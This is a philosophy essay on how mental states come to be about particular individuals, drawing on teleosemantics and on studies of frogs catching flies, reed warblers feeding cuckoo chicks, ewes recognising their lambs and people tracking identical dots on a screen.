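Recent work has tried to break the deadlock between Millikan and Neander. Artiga distinguishes two problems. The horizontal problem concerns different stages of the causal path, such as the fly and the light it reflects. The vertical problem concerns different properties of a single thing, such as being a fly, being small and being nutritious. He illustrates both with dragonflies, which have neurons that respond to small targets moving in particular directions and guide the dragonfly to its prey about 95% of the time. He thinks Millikan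 solves the horizontal problem but not the vertical one, since a mosquito's nutritional value, small size and lack of poison all help explain why catching it was good for the dragonfly.

We could say that the state represents all these properties together. Nicholas Agar proposed that the frog represents small, dark, moving food. But including every property that mattered would produce a long list, and no biologist would say that a dragonfly represents all of it. Neander remarked that a theory on which every mental state means that today is Tuesday would also solve the indeterminacy problem, so a theory has to give the right answer as well as a definite one.

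Martínez proposes constructing one content from the candidates instead of choosing among them. Some properties tend to occur together because of an underlying cause. Peaches, for example, are orange, round and nutritious because of how they grow. Philosophers call such a group a homeostatic property cluster. Martínez starts with the properties a detector relied on while it was spreading through the population, derives the cluster they belong to, and takes that cluster as the content. For a creature that eats only peaches, the content is that there is a peach here, which seems right. What the content should be is less clear for a toad that eats beetles, worms and woodlice, whose common properties have no very specific underlying cause.

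Artiga's explanation-based teleosemantics aims to combine the best features of Millikan's and Martínez's approaches. One natural way to do this would be to look for the property that explains the others. Being a mosquito explains why something is small, dark and nutritious, but not vice versa. This is a principled reason to prefer the middle of the sequence to either end, although it faces the same difficulty with animals that eat many kinds of prey.

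Bergman thinks we should accept the indeterminacy, at least for simple creatures. He points out that philosophers disagree both about which theory is right and about what a correct theory should say about the frog. He argues that the best explanation for this is that there is no single correct answer. This seems too quick, since people can disagree for a long time about a question that has an answer. *Living with semantic indeterminacy* (Bergman 2024) gives a better argument, which starts from what we want content to do. We want it to set a standard that a state can fail to meet, to make sense of the behaviour the state causes, and to be something the state carries information about. A state with several contents can do all of this. If a frog snaps at a fly, its behaviour makes sense whether we say that it detected a fly or that it detected food. The indeterminacy is also limited, since some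 contents, such as that today is Tuesday, are not candidates at all.

In 2021 Bergman compared this indeterminacy to the vagueness of a word like "tall", but by 2024 he had concluded that the two are probably different. He argues that human beliefs do not share the indeterminacy, because combining them in inferences makes their contents definite. Artiga is less willing to accept the indeterminacy, because cognitive science also attributes contents to many human brain states that are not beliefs. Others are still looking for a definite answer for the frog. For example, *Frogs recognize prey* (Withrington 2024) defends a "causal-behavioral" version of teleosemantics.

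### This fly, or whatever is there

All the candidates so far are general. Bergman's fuller statement of the content of the frog's state is "there is a fly at coordinates x". Suppose we replace the fly with another healthy one, in the same place, just before the tongue arrives. The state is still true, whichever candidate we prefer, and the frog gets just as good a meal.

The location narrows down the possible flies, because there may be only one at that place at that moment. But the content is still general, like the heating device's beliefs about whatever room stood at certain coordinates.

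Teleosemantics can use causation to connect the state with this particular fly. Light from this fly, not from its twin across the pond, set off the state. The sun and the frog's own retina are also among the causes, but the function of the frog's visual system explains why we should pick out the fly instead. In Cummins's terms, the fly could then be the state's target while the content remains general, so the frog would represent this thing here as food.

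There is some reason to think that location alone is not enough to determine what the toad's state is about. Ewert reports that toads snap at the front end of a black stripe moving like a worm against a white background. When the stripe is white and the background black, they aim at its back end and usually snap just behind it. It is natural to say the toad was after the stripe and missed. If its state were only about what was at a certain place, we could say that there was no prey there, but not that the toad got the stripe's location wrong. To say that, we need a connection between the state and the stripe that doesn't depend on the toad getting the location right, and the causal connection is the obvious choice.

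However, it isn't clear that the frog's history of selection supports this. Suppose one fly sets off the snap and darts away, and the frog catches another that has taken its place. If the state was about the first fly, the frog caught the wrong one. But no ancestral frog was worse off for catching the wrong fly. A defender could reply that the persistence of one fly helped explain the frogs' success, since there was usually food where the tongue landed *because* the fly that had set off the snap was still there. This is true, but the fly's persistence was only a means of getting food to the right place. So we have another version of the indeterminacy problem, in which "there is food there" and "that thing is food" fit the same history. Bergman's willingness to accept both is especially appealing here, because nothing a frog does would require us to choose.

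Frogs also do little to keep track of a particular fly. Lettvin and colleagues observed that a frog's eyes, unlike ours, don't move to follow prey. Valdez and Nishikawa (1997) noted that biologists had described frog feeding as ballistic, meaning that the frog can't correct a strike once it has begun. Their own study, however, examined how frogs adjust their feeding to what they sense. If the strike is ballistic, the frog loses even the kind of connection the torpedo has with its target ship. A toad does better, since it often turns and follows its prey before snapping, but this connection also ends when the prey disappears.

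If the fly escapes and comes back an hour later, the frog has no need to recognise it as the same fly. Wang and Ewert describe how toads and frogs turn less and less often towards a prey dummy that they have seen repeatedly, but the animals could do this by getting used to the dummy's pattern rather than by recognising the particular dummy. If so, they would presumably turn just as rarely towards a new dummy with the same pattern.

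Rama (2024), in *The Phylogeny Fallacy and Teleosemantics*, raises a more general worry about using evolution to explain what a creature's states are about now. He argues that a theory of aboutness must identify the present properties that make those states about things, as well as their history. Teleosemantic theorists may resist this for the general content, but they should accept something like it for the particular fly. No ancestor of the frog met that fly, so any connection with it must come from the frog's own life. Selection could still give an animal a mechanism for keeping track of one individual, if its ancestors did better by finding the same individual again than by accepting another like it. But frogs hunting flies did equally well whichever fly they caught, so selection had no such reason to give them one.

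## A warbler feeding a cuckoo, and a ewe that knows her lamb

A parent's success depends on which youngster it feeds, whereas a frog does equally well with any fly. A ewe that gives milk to another ewe's lamb has less for her own. If a pair of reed warblers raises a cuckoo, that nest produces no young warblers. So parents are a good place to look for an ability to keep track of one individual.

Ewes have such a capacity and reed warblers apparently don't. Comparing them tests the simplest purpose-only account, according to which a parent's feeding states are about whatever the feeding is for. In both species, feeding has the biological purpose of raising the parent's own offspring. If that purpose determined what the states are about, the ewe's and the warbler's would be about their own offspring in the same way.

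### What makes a warbler bring food

The common cuckoo is a brood parasite, meaning it leaves other birds, its hosts, to raise its young. Davies (1999), in *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts*, reports that the female lays one egg in a host's nest in less than ten seconds. The chick hatches before the hosts' own and, while still naked and blind, pushes their eggs and any chicks out of the nest. The hosts then feed it for about five weeks, even when it weighs six times as much as they do.

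Reed warblers feed a single cuckoo chick as much as a whole brood of their own. To find out why, Davies, Kilner and Noble (1998, *Nestling cuckoos, Cuculus canorus, exploit hosts with begging calls*) put single blackbird or song thrush chicks, as heavy as a cuckoo, into reed warblers' nests. The warblers fed these chicks less than they would have fed a cuckoo, so size was not the explanation. But when loudspeakers beside the chick played a cuckoo's begging calls, the warblers fed it as much as they would have fed a cuckoo. Recordings of a brood of reed warblers had the same effect.

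The rate of calling seems to be what matters. A reed warbler chick calls about 0.3 times a second and a whole brood about 3.6 times, while a lone cuckoo calls about 5.6 times. Blackbird and thrush chicks call only about once a second. Warblers also respond to the sight of open mouths, and the cuckoo, which has only one to show, makes up for this by calling rapidly. Kilner told Sridhar (2017), in the interview *Revisiting Kilner et al. 1999*, that cuckoo chicks "just tap into the existing rules" of communication between nestlings and parents. She also mentioned a Japanese discovery that the chick of another species, Horsfield's hawk-cuckoo, displays bare patches of skin on its wings that look like extra mouths.

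These rules seem to concern how much begging comes from the nest, regardless of who is begging. But they differ between species. In a playback experiment with barn swallows, which cuckoos seldom use as hosts, *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* found that cuckoo calls did not make the parents bring more food, and that males brought less.

### Why a warbler accepts any chick

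Reed warblers learn what their own eggs look like, and Davies reports that they rejected badly matched model eggs at 69% of nests. The closely related Oriental reed warbler keeps this ability when it has chicks to feed. *Oriental reed warblers retain strong egg recognition abilities during the nestling stage* reports a rejection rate of 82% in 17 tests at that stage. It is puzzling that birds that throw out a strange egg will feed a strange chick.

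Arnon Lotem's explanation, which Davies describes, is that birds can safely learn to recognise their eggs but not their chicks. A bird's first clutch contains its own eggs even if there is a cuckoo's egg among them, so a bird that learns from it will go on accepting its own. But if a cuckoo chick has emptied the first nest, it is the only chick the parents see, and parents that learned from it would reject their own chicks in every later year. Lotem showed that they do better with the rule "accept any chick in my nest". So a bird can be more successful at raising its own young by following a rule that doesn't distinguish them from others.

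Discriminating doesn't always pay even with eggs. Davies and his colleagues estimated that a reed warbler trying to remove a well-matched cuckoo egg picks the wrong egg 30% of the time. When it picks correctly, it keeps an average of 2.5 of its own eggs, because it sometimes breaks one in the process. When it picks wrongly, the cuckoo stays and the warbler raises nothing. Rejecting is therefore worth 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75 eggs in a parasitised nest, where accepting is worth none. In a nest without a cuckoo, a bird that accepts everything keeps all four eggs, while one that makes the same mistakes keeps an average of 3.6. If *q* is the proportion of nests with a cuckoo egg, accepting is better as long as

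4(1 − *q*) > 1.75*q* + 3.6(1 − *q*),

which is true when *q* is below about 19%. The figure for Britain as a whole is 6%. Like Cummins's field mouse, the warbler can do better with the less accurate system.

Some hosts do reject cuckoo chicks. In one study, reed warblers deserted about 15% of them, though perhaps only because a cuckoo needs care for longer than a normal brood. *Ejecting chick cheats* argues that biologists were misled by judging chicks by how they look to humans, when hosts may attend to ultraviolet colours or sounds. Female superb fairy-wrens in Australia are the clearest example of rejection. According to the University of Cambridge, hosts abandon cuckoo chicks at 40% of nests, and females are more likely to do so if the begging call sounds wrong. They also use a chick being alone in the nest as a cue, and they get better at spotting cuckoos with experience of their own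 broods.

Neither cue identifies a particular chick. A fairy-wren's own chick would be alone if its siblings died, and another pair's chick would presumably make the right sort of call. The fairy-wren has a way of telling cuckoos from fairy-wrens, which is a distinction between kinds.

### The ewe's first hours

At first a ewe is not selective either, and will accept any newborn lamb wet with amniotic fluid. The fluid repels ewes during pregnancy but strongly attracts them around the time they give birth. *The main but not the accessory olfactory system is involved* reports that ewes at this stage prefer a model lamb smeared with the fluid to a clean one. Washing the fluid off real lambs often disrupts mothering, especially in inexperienced ewes.

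Over the next two to four hours, the ewe learns the smell of her own lamb and begins to reject others. Smell works only within about 25 centimetres, according to *Neurophysiological Mechanisms of Cow–Calf Bonding in Buffalo and Other Farm Animals*. After a few days, lambs learn to walk in front of their mother and then stand beside her, facing the other way, so she can smell their rears as a final check. *The Effect of Environment and Husbandry Practices on Sheep Welfare* reports that by about 12 hours after the birth, she can also recognise the lamb from a distance by sight and sound.

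*Ewe-lamb bond of experienced and inexperienced mothers undernourished during gestation* describes a test of selectivity about two hours after lambing. Twelve experienced and nine first-time mothers each met their own lamb and another ewe's. The averages were as follows.

| Behaviour | Experienced, own lamb | Experienced, alien lamb | First-time, own lamb | First-time, alien lamb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
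| Times the ewe accepted the lamb at the udder | 1.7 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Times she refused it the udder | 0.6 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Aggressive acts | 0.08 | 3.4 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Seconds the lamb spent near the udder | 37.2 | 19.7 | 27.7 | 4.9 |

The differences in refusals and aggression were statistically significant in both groups. The difference in time near the udder was significant only for first-time mothers, and the difference in acceptances was not significant in either group. These ewes had been underfed during pregnancy and were tested early, at two hours, so the test may understate how selective a healthy ewe becomes.

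*Dairy Buffalo Behavior* cites an experiment in which ewes that could not smell failed to recognise their lambs and let others suck. *Amygdala Represents Diverse Forms of Intangible Knowledge* summarises work by Keller and colleagues, who used a local anaesthetic to switch off parts of the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain, during the hours when the bond normally forms. The ewes could still perceive and remember smells, but they suckled any lamb. One hypothesis is that they recognised their own lamb's scent but did not treat it as special. If so, being selective takes more than telling smells apart.

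### Which bird the warbler has in mind

These experiments count against the simplest account based on purpose alone. Feeding has the same biological purpose for both parents, but only the ewe has a capacity tied to one particular youngster.

A more careful purpose-only theorist will reply that use matters too, and that the ewe uses her states differently, since she turns other lambs away. This is correct, but the problem of the thermostats in the two flats returns. If two ewes on different farms have lambs that smell the same, the ewes' uses of their states differ only in which lamb each ewe has dealt with.

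It is less clear what the warbler's state is about. Its own lost young are the least plausible candidate. If the cuckoo threw them out before they hatched, the warbler never met them as chicks. Nothing about them guides its feeding now, and they are connected to that feeding only through the feeding's biological purpose.

The cuckoo is a better candidate, because its calls guide the warbler and it receives the food, and someone who thinks a state is about the object acted on would choose it. But in the playback experiment, the calls that increased the feeding came from a loudspeaker, while the food went to a thrush. If we swapped the cuckoo for another of the same size between visits, the warbler would presumably keep feeding as before. Its connection with this cuckoo seems to last no longer than each visit, like the frog's connection with a fly.

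So the warbler's state is probably something like "there are hungry young in this nest", which isn't about any particular bird. If the state is about anything particular, it is more likely the nest than the chick, because Lotem's rule requires the warbler to find its own nest again but not to recognise the chicks in it.

Whether the warbler is in error depends on the theory. A full cuckoo may end the warbler's urge to feed, and reinforce feeding, as well as a full brood does. If so, on Whyte's account the warbler gets what it wants and has made no mistake. For Papineau, selection favoured that urge because it led to surviving offspring, so the warbler's belief-like state is false. Millikan would agree, since feeding in response to begging helped ancestral warblers when the begging came from their own young. Neander could say that the state accurately represents a certain amount of calling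 and open mouth. A causal theorist can explain why the state is about the cuckoo on this visit, but still needs to say whether its content is *hungry chick*, which fits the cuckoo, or *my chick*, which doesn't. For Hutto and Myin, the cuckoo exploits the warbler without making anything in it false.

None of these theories gives us reason to say that the warbler has mistaken the cuckoo for a particular chick. To make that mistake, the warbler would need a mental state about that chick.

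### Meeting the same thing again

Millikan's later work suggests that the ewe, unlike the warbler, can reidentify her young, that is, recognise them as the same again. Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013) explain in *Millikan and Her Critics* that she takes our basic concepts of things in the world to be abilities to reidentify them. These abilities let us gather information about one thing over many meetings. What we learn about a cat today is useful tomorrow only if we can tell that we have met a cat again.

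Millikan calls the things we can learn about in this way substances. A substance keeps many of its properties from one meeting to the next, and does so for some underlying reason. Kinds such as cats and stuffs such as water are substances, and so are individuals. *Ruth Millikan's On Clear and Confused Ideas* (Papineau and Shea, 2002) discusses the example of Xavier. Someone who learns that he knows Greek can expect him to know it next time, but not to be wearing the same clothes.

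The ewe fits this account well. In the first hours she knows her lamb only by its smell, but while it is close enough to smell, she can also see and hear it. By the end of the day she recognises it across a field. It seems that smell let her connect what she saw and heard on several occasions with one lamb, and that she can now use what she learned when the lamb is too far away to smell. If she goes to the lamb with the right bleat and then checks its smell, she is treating the lamb she hears and the lamb she smells as one animal.

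Responding to an individual in the same way each time is not enough to reidentify it. Millikan describes Zak, a professor with amnesia, who reads his doctor's name tag every morning and says "Hello, Dr. Helm". Zak has the same thought each day but never remembers having met the doctor, and Millikan denies that Zak can reidentify him. The warbler may likewise respond to one chick in the same way all day without treating it as the chick it fed earlier.

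We still need to know how an ability comes to have one individual as its object. According to Papineau and Shea, Millikan holds that the object is whatever the ability has the purpose of identifying. She denies that it is determined by the cues we use, which she calls our conception of the thing and which can be poor or even mistaken. Purposes usually come from a history of selection. But none of the ewe's ancestors ever met this lamb, so it is unclear how selection could give her an ability whose purpose is to identify it.

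This is a version of what Polo Camacho and Symons, in *Millikan's biological explanation of mental representation*, call the problem of novel contents. They point out that "novel" is ambiguous, since a particular rabbit may be new to a coyote that has met plenty of other rabbits. They also describe a reply by Justin Garson and Papineau, who draw on Millikan's idea that animals can form new tracking mechanisms during their lives through selection within the individual.

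Millikan's theory of derived functions explains how something new can have a purpose. A chameleon's skin mechanism has the function of matching the skin to whatever surface the animal is on. If the chameleon sits on a surface that no chameleon has sat on before, the resulting pattern has the function of hiding it there. Papineau and Shea apply the same reasoning to faces. Selection favoured our ability to learn faces because it helped our ancestors recognise people, so when I learn a new person's face, the purpose of my new ability is to recognise that person. The ewe likewise inherits a mechanism for learning to recognise the lamb she has just borne. When it operates on this lamb, it produces an ability whose function is to recognise this lamb.

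Teleosemantics can therefore allow for singular content. The history of the species explains why the ewe's ability is for recognising an individual, and her own meetings with the lamb explain which individual it is. This explanation combines selection with a causal relation, so a theorist who appeals only to purpose can't adopt it as it stands.

### Whichever lamb smells like this

A sceptic may say that the ewe's state is still general, perhaps about whichever lamb smells like this. Richard Fumerton makes the related suggestion, about Millikan's substances in general, that what we first recognise may be complexes of properties.

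Suppose a shepherd wraps an orphan lamb in the coat of a ewe's own lamb, so that it smells right to her, and she lets it suckle. If her state is about whichever lamb has that smell, she has made no mistake, but if it is about her own lamb, she has mistaken the orphan for that lamb.

Ryder and colleagues report that Millikan replied to Fumerton with the example of a baby who recognises its mother by her smell and voice. Responding to these cues serves only to help the baby respond appropriately to its mother, so the baby's concept is of her and not of the smell. The same is true of the ewe, because ancestral ewes gained nothing from the smell itself and lost milk whenever it led them to the wrong lamb.

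We could not make this argument for the frog. Neander could still insist that the ewe's nose represents a smell. We can accept this about the early stages of smelling and still hold that the ability that uses the smell is about the lamb. Keller's results fit this division, because his ewes kept their sense of smell but lost their selectivity.

A more serious rival interpretation is that the ewe's state is about any offspring of hers. Her ancestors benefited from feeding their own offspring, but when they had twins, mistaking one for the other would have made no difference, provided both got enough milk. So benefits alone don't show that a ewe with twins has a separate state about each one.

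The function of gathering information helps here. One twin's bleat is a poor guide to the other's, so a ewe that learns each lamb's voice has to keep what she learns about one separate from what she learns about the other. Otherwise she would go to the wrong lamb. Such a ewe can reasonably be said to have two abilities, one for each twin. But if a ewe merely accepts any lamb with either of two smells, and learns nothing about one that she doesn't apply to the other, "one of mine" may describe her state better.

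Suppose a shepherd swaps a ewe's newborn for another lamb before she has learned her own lamb's smell. She learns the stranger's smell and, three days later, accepts it from among the flock. Here too the two readings disagree, because she is wrong if her state means only "one of mine" but right if it means "that lamb again". Millikan's theory doesn't clearly favour either answer, because the learning mechanism succeeded in the past by enabling ewes to recognise their own lambs, and this lamb is not hers. It is probably best to say that she has correctly recognised the lamb but is wrong to treat it as her offspring. The warbler's only mistake is likewise to treat the cuckoo as its offspring.

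### Two lambs taken for one

One way a ewe can confuse two lambs is by misidentifying one as the other. Suppose she has known her lamb for a week, and one evening she lets another ewe's lamb suck because she takes it for her own. Her ability to recognise her lamb developed through dealings with that lamb, and she has applied it to a different one. A causal theorist would agree that she has misidentified it, since her memories of the smell and bleat come from her own lamb. Someone who judged her state only by whether it led to a lamb sucking contentedly would find no error.

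Now suppose that her lamb and the neighbour's lay together from the first hour and picked up each other's smell. The ewe never learned to tell them apart, and she treats them as a single lamb with the bleat of one and the markings of the other. Millikan calls a concept like this equivocal and gives the example of jade, a concept people formed from information about two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. When the ewe accepts the neighbour's lamb, it is no longer obvious that she has mistaken it for her own, because she developed the ability she is using by dealing with both. We could appeal to the function of the learning mechanism, which favours her own lamb, but what she has learned is true partly of one lamb and partly of the other.

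According to Ryder and colleagues, Millikan thinks contradictions help us discover such confusions. If the ewe hears the familiar bleat from across the field while the "same" lamb is at her udder, something is wrong, because one lamb can't be in two places at once. She might then begin to treat them as two lambs, but she would also have to work out which lamb each thing she had learned was about. Millikan compares accepting an identity to merging two files, and she doubts that we can usually separate them again without guesswork. Papineau and Shea disagree in the case of people, who can easily come to doubt that Cary Grant was Archie Leach after years of believing it, but a ewe may have to start again by smelling each lamb.

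Millikan's account is more convincing about recognising a lamb than about thinking of an absent one. The philosopher Louise Antony objects that the main role of concepts is to let us think about things, and that recognition is only one of their uses. If the ewe's lamb goes missing and she searches the field, we would like to say that she is looking for that lamb. Her ability to recognise it explains why she walks past the others and stops when she finds it. It doesn't yet explain what makes her search a search for that lamb before she has found any.

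## Identical dots on a screen

A ewe can pick out her lamb because it smells different from the others. Pylyshyn and Storm (1988), in *Tracking multiple independent targets*, tested whether people can keep track of particular objects that all look the same. Psychologists have since used their method, multiple-object tracking, in many studies of visual attention.

### Following crosses that look the same

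In the first experiment, seven students watched ten white crosses on a black screen. Between one and five of the crosses flashed for ten seconds to mark them as targets. Then the flashing stopped, and all ten moved for 7 to 15 seconds, changing speed and direction at random. The students had to keep their eyes on a square in the middle. At some point a solid square briefly replaced one cross, and they had to press a key if and only if that cross was a target. In many later versions the objects are dots, and the viewer picks out all the targets at the end.

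Even with five targets, the students responded to 85.6% of the flashes on targets. They could not have done this by looking carefully at the crosses at the end, because a target then looked just like the other crosses and only its history made it a target. Pylyshyn and Storm kept the crosses at least 0.75 degrees of visual angle apart, so that it was always clear which was which.

Perhaps the students used a list of places. A student could attend to the first target, note where it was, do the same for the others, and then return to the first place on the list. She would take the nearest cross to be the target, note its new position and carry on. This goes wrong if another cross has moved nearer, so in the second experiment, with four targets among eight crosses, Pylyshyn and Storm made the crosses faster and kept each one close to another. They then used the animations to calculate how well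 this method would work. Even with attention moving at the fastest speed any study had reported, it would succeed less than 8% of the time, or less than 20% if the student also predicted where each cross was heading. A simulation with attention moving at a more typical speed, which also let her recover lost targets by luck, reached about 40%. The eleven participants identified 87% of the flashes on targets.

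They might instead have followed three targets and guessed about the fourth. A flash on a target would then fall on one of those three with a probability of 3/4. Pylyshyn and Storm put the chance of being right when following a single target at 0.979, and cubed it for three targets, which gives about 0.94. If the flash fell on the fourth target, the viewer would have to choose at random among three answers: a target, another cross, or empty space. Her expected score would be

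(3/4 × 0.94) + (1/4 × 1/3) ≈ 0.79,

which is still significantly below 0.87. So people apparently do follow several objects at once, although the first experiment found that they become slower and less accurate as the number of targets rises.

Researchers disagree about why people can track only a few objects at once. Pylyshyn thought that vision needs a separate device to track each object and has only about four of them. Alvarez and Franconeri (2007) argue in *How many objects can you track* that the targets share a limited resource. If so, the number of targets a person can follow should depend on how demanding each one is to track.

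### When the dots change colour or disappear

Colour affects tracking, though less than one might expect. In a more recent experiment, *How Do Humans Perform in Multiple Object Tracking With Unstable Features* found that colour changes made tracking worse only when the objects fell into four colour groups or each had its own colour. A second experiment varied how often the colours changed. More frequent changes made tracking worse when the targets had one or two colours between them, but not when all the objects were the same colour or all were different.

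People seem to rely on colour more when movement is a poor guide. *Multiple-target tracking in human and machine vision* describes an experiment in which coloured spheres moved across a floor and the whole scene suddenly rotated. Viewers did better if each sphere kept its colour through the rotation, and worse if the spheres swapped colours. The researchers concluded that people use both location and surface features, weighting each by how available and reliable it is.

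Viewers can even use colour instead of tracking individual dots. *Design guidelines for animated data visualization based on perceptual capacity limits* notes that they can follow all the dots of one colour by attending to anything that has it. But someone who follows red dots this way is in a general state, not one about particular dots, because any red dot would do as well as another. It therefore matters that Pylyshyn and Storm's crosses were identical, since viewers could not use colour to follow them.

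Brief disappearances need not disrupt tracking either. In *Tracking Multiple Items Through Occlusion*, Scholl and Pylyshyn (1999) asked people to follow four of eight objects that sometimes passed behind barriers. People did as well as when nothing hid the objects, but they did worse when the objects shrank to nothing and later grew back, even though the objects disappeared and reappeared at the same times and rates. An object that passes behind something else disappears gradually along a fixed edge, and vision apparently treats this as a sign that the object still exists.

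When a dot comes out from behind a barrier, something has to connect it with the dot that went in. Franconeri, Pylyshyn and Scholl (2012), in *A simple proximity heuristic allows tracking of multiple objects through occlusion*, found that only the distance between the two points mattered. Viewers tracked dots no worse when a dot's direction changed by 60 degrees while it was hidden than when it changed by 30. In another experiment, viewers tracked 68% of the dots correctly when the dots reappeared at the far edge of the barrier, where one would expect them. They tracked 79% correctly when the dots emerged too early, from the middle of the barrier, and 60% when the dots emerged beyond it. Viewers did best when a dot came out close to where it went in, so they weren't predicting where it would come out.

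Infants face a similar problem. Wilcox (1999), in *Object individuation*, showed them one object going behind a screen and a different-looking one coming out. If the screen is too narrow to hide both, infants who think there are two objects should find this odd and look for longer. At four and a half months, infants distinguished objects by shape and size. They did not use pattern until seven and a half months, or colour until eleven and a half. So young infants use some of an object's features, but not its colour, to decide whether it is the same one.

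### A finger on each object

Pylyshyn explained tracking with visual indexes, or FINSTs, short for "fingers of instantiation". He proposed that vision attaches a few indexes to things in view, and that each index stays with its object as the object moves. Similarly, if you close your eyes and put a finger on each of two objects, you can tell which is further to the left and keep touching them as they move, even if you have no idea what they are. An index works like a pointer in a computer program, which gives access to data without recording what the data are. Pylyshyn thought we need indexes even to see that one thing is above another, because vision has to pick out both things before it can compare them.

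The related theory of object files, which Kahneman, Treisman and Gibbs proposed in 1992, adds a place to store information. As Hollingworth and Franconeri (2009) describe it, vision assigns a marker to an object's position, and the marker moves with the object. Vision can attach the object's colour, shape and other features to the marker, and these features form the contents of the file.

If Pylyshyn is right, a dot's effect on the eye connects an index to that dot, and no description of the dot is needed. This would be useful to representational theories, because the causal relation can select one of several identical objects, which neither resemblance nor a match of structure could do.

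A rival view holds that the viewer's state is about whatever is at a certain place, which she keeps updating. Franconeri and colleagues' results may seem to support this view, since viewers evidently use location to find a dot again. But how we find an object can differ from what our state is about, as the ewe's use of smell suggested. Suppose a target goes behind a barrier and stays there, while another dot comes out near where the target disappeared, and the viewer follows the new dot. If her state was about whatever emerged nearest to that place, she has made no mistake, yet she would surely say she had lost her target.

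The description is also hard to state. "Whatever is nearest to where *this* was a moment ago" already refers to a particular dot. We can avoid this by describing the target as whatever is nearest to where something was that was itself nearest to where something was, and so on back to the start of the trial. But this description would get longer at every moment, and it is hard to believe that viewers represent it. It is simpler to suppose that vision carries out each step without describing it. A description of the dot's path does not fit the evidence well either, because viewers seem to ignore a dot's heading when they find it again.

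### Who decides which dot is right?

The argument against purpose-only accounts relied on the premise that success depends only on what an object does for the agent. The tracking task looks like a counterexample, because its success condition already distinguishes between identical objects. No cross is more useful to the students than another, but a response is correct only if it selects a cross that flashed.

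However, the computer's labels determine the right answer because the experimenter decided that they would. Suppose a fault in the program swaps the labels of a target and another cross halfway through a trial. The computer will then mark a student wrong even if she followed the target perfectly. It would be absurd to conclude that her mental state was about the other cross all along.

A purpose-only theorist can reply that what matters is the student's own goal of responding to crosses that flashed. This reply works better here than it did for Jones and his aunt, because the student's goal is general. She can meet it by responding to any cross that flashed, but her success still depends on whether the cross in front of her flashed.

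But this goal divides the crosses into only two groups. If two targets pass close to each other and the student mistakes each for the other, her answers will still be correct. Such mistakes seem to be common, since *Some puzzling findings in multiple object tracking* reports that people who track the targets successfully are poor at recalling which was which. The paper argues that they must still follow each target individually, because the task requires matching each one with itself from moment to moment. So the student has a separate connection with each target, although her success depends only on whether a cross is a target. Her success can't explain why one of these connections is with this target and not another.

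Causal contact explains that, but it doesn't by itself explain how she could be wrong. If an index jumps from one target to another, it is simply attached to the second, much as the torpedo follows the louder ship. An object file explains this better. Suppose the file records that this cross started in the top left corner, and its marker jumps to a cross that started in the bottom right. The file now misrepresents the cross it is attached to. We could also say that it is still about the first cross but wrong about where that cross is. These descriptions correspond to the two ways of understanding the record of the open window after the electrician moved the heating device.

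In some experiments, the identity of the dots is partly the experimenter's decision. In Franconeri and colleagues' displays, the computer stopped drawing a dot on one side of a barrier and immediately began drawing one somewhere else, so no dot crossed the space behind the barrier. It was the same dot mainly because the program treated it as the same. By contrast, if a lamb goes behind a barn, there is a fact about which lamb comes out, regardless of how anyone keeps track of it.

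So the experimenter set the standard of success and sometimes helped to supply the objects, but she did not supply the student's ability to pick out a cross. She could only tell the student which crosses to follow by making them flash. This would not have worked unless the student could see particular crosses and keep track of them, so in that respect the connection with an object comes before success.

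### Burge on seeing a particular body

Tyler Burge's *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) defends a similar priority for perception in general. According to Coliva's *Critical notice of Origins of Objectivity* (2012), Burge holds that every perception has a singular element, which picks out a particular thing, and a general element, which attributes something to it. When someone sees a table as square, the singular element picks out that table and the general element attributes squareness to it. Neither element requires language or thought. Burge does not accept the common view that a singular state needs an existing object in the case of perception, because the singular element can fail to pick anything out.

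Burge thinks that a sensory system perceives, rather than merely senses, if and only if it has perceptual constancies, which are abilities to perceive something as the same while its effects on the senses change. Adams and Maher, in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, give the example of walking around a square table. The image on the retina keeps changing shape, and a table of another shape could have produced any one of these images, but we still see a single square table. Vision does this through automatic processes that favour the causes most likely in our usual surroundings.

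He denies that smell has any, so on his view the ewe does not perceive her lamb by its smell. Coliva doubts this kind of claim. She points out that salmon return to where a smell is stronger, and in doing so seem to treat it as the same smell throughout.

Perceiving something *as a body* takes more. The creature must be able to distinguish a three-dimensional figure from its background, represent it as bounded and cohesive, and track it over time. Burge does not require the creature to track the figure in motion or behind barriers. Following dots on a flat screen uses a closely related ability, although the dots are not bodies.

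Constancies explain how we see the shape of a table and not just the shape of its image on the retina, but they don't explain which table we see. If someone swapped the table for a perfect duplicate while we blinked, the same constancies would produce the same impression of a square table. That is why it matters that Burge also requires an accurate perception to have been caused by the thing it is a perception of.

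Coliva notes that many philosophers would say reference proper begins only in thought, and she finds Burge's account of how thoughts get their objects from perception too sketchy. This matters because a student can still wonder where the third target was heading after the screen goes dark. We need to know how the student's connection to the target, which depended on seeing it, can survive once it is out of sight.

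### Accuracy and survival

Burge rejects the teleosemantic attempt to explain accuracy by biological function, arguing that there is a "root mismatch" between the two. A function contributes to survival and reproduction, which is a practical matter, whereas accuracy is a relation between a state and what it represents. He imagines an animal like a rabbit that flees from many dangers that aren't there. The exercise makes it better at escaping from real predators, so its state can be inaccurate without any biological failure.

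In *The Function of Perception*, Graham (2014) thinks this argument relies on the false premise that an effect can be a trait's function only if it directly furthers survival and reproduction. A polar bear's white fur has the function of matching the snow, but matching the snow is useful only because it hides the bear from its prey. Pumping blood, too, is useful only because of what the blood then does. Accuracy can likewise be a function because it helps an animal to find food or avoid a cliff. As for the rabbit, Graham replies that a mechanism can have two functions. A false alarm may fulfil one, by exercising the animal, but fail at the other, which is to represent danger correctly. If the animal often represented real predators in the wrong place, it might run straight towards them.

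Graham's reply refutes the claim that accuracy cannot be a biological function. It does not show that we can explain accuracy in biological terms, because we have to understand accuracy before we can say that something has the function of being accurate. Burge could accept Graham's examples and still hold that representation is basic.

In *Burge on representation and biological function*, Vicente attempts the further step with a theory of Dretske's. Suppose an inner state usually occurs when something nearby changes suddenly, and comes to make the animal run. Selection preserves the state because running at such moments is useful. Vicente argues that the state thereby acquires two functions, making the animal run and indicating sudden changes. During a false alarm it performs the first and fails at the second, so the mismatch is between two biological functions. Vicente adds that the same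 mismatch can occur in simple sensory detectors, which Burge himself explains by correlation and biological function. This seems a good objection, because Burge needs some further reason to think the mismatch rules out a biological explanation of perception but not of sensing.

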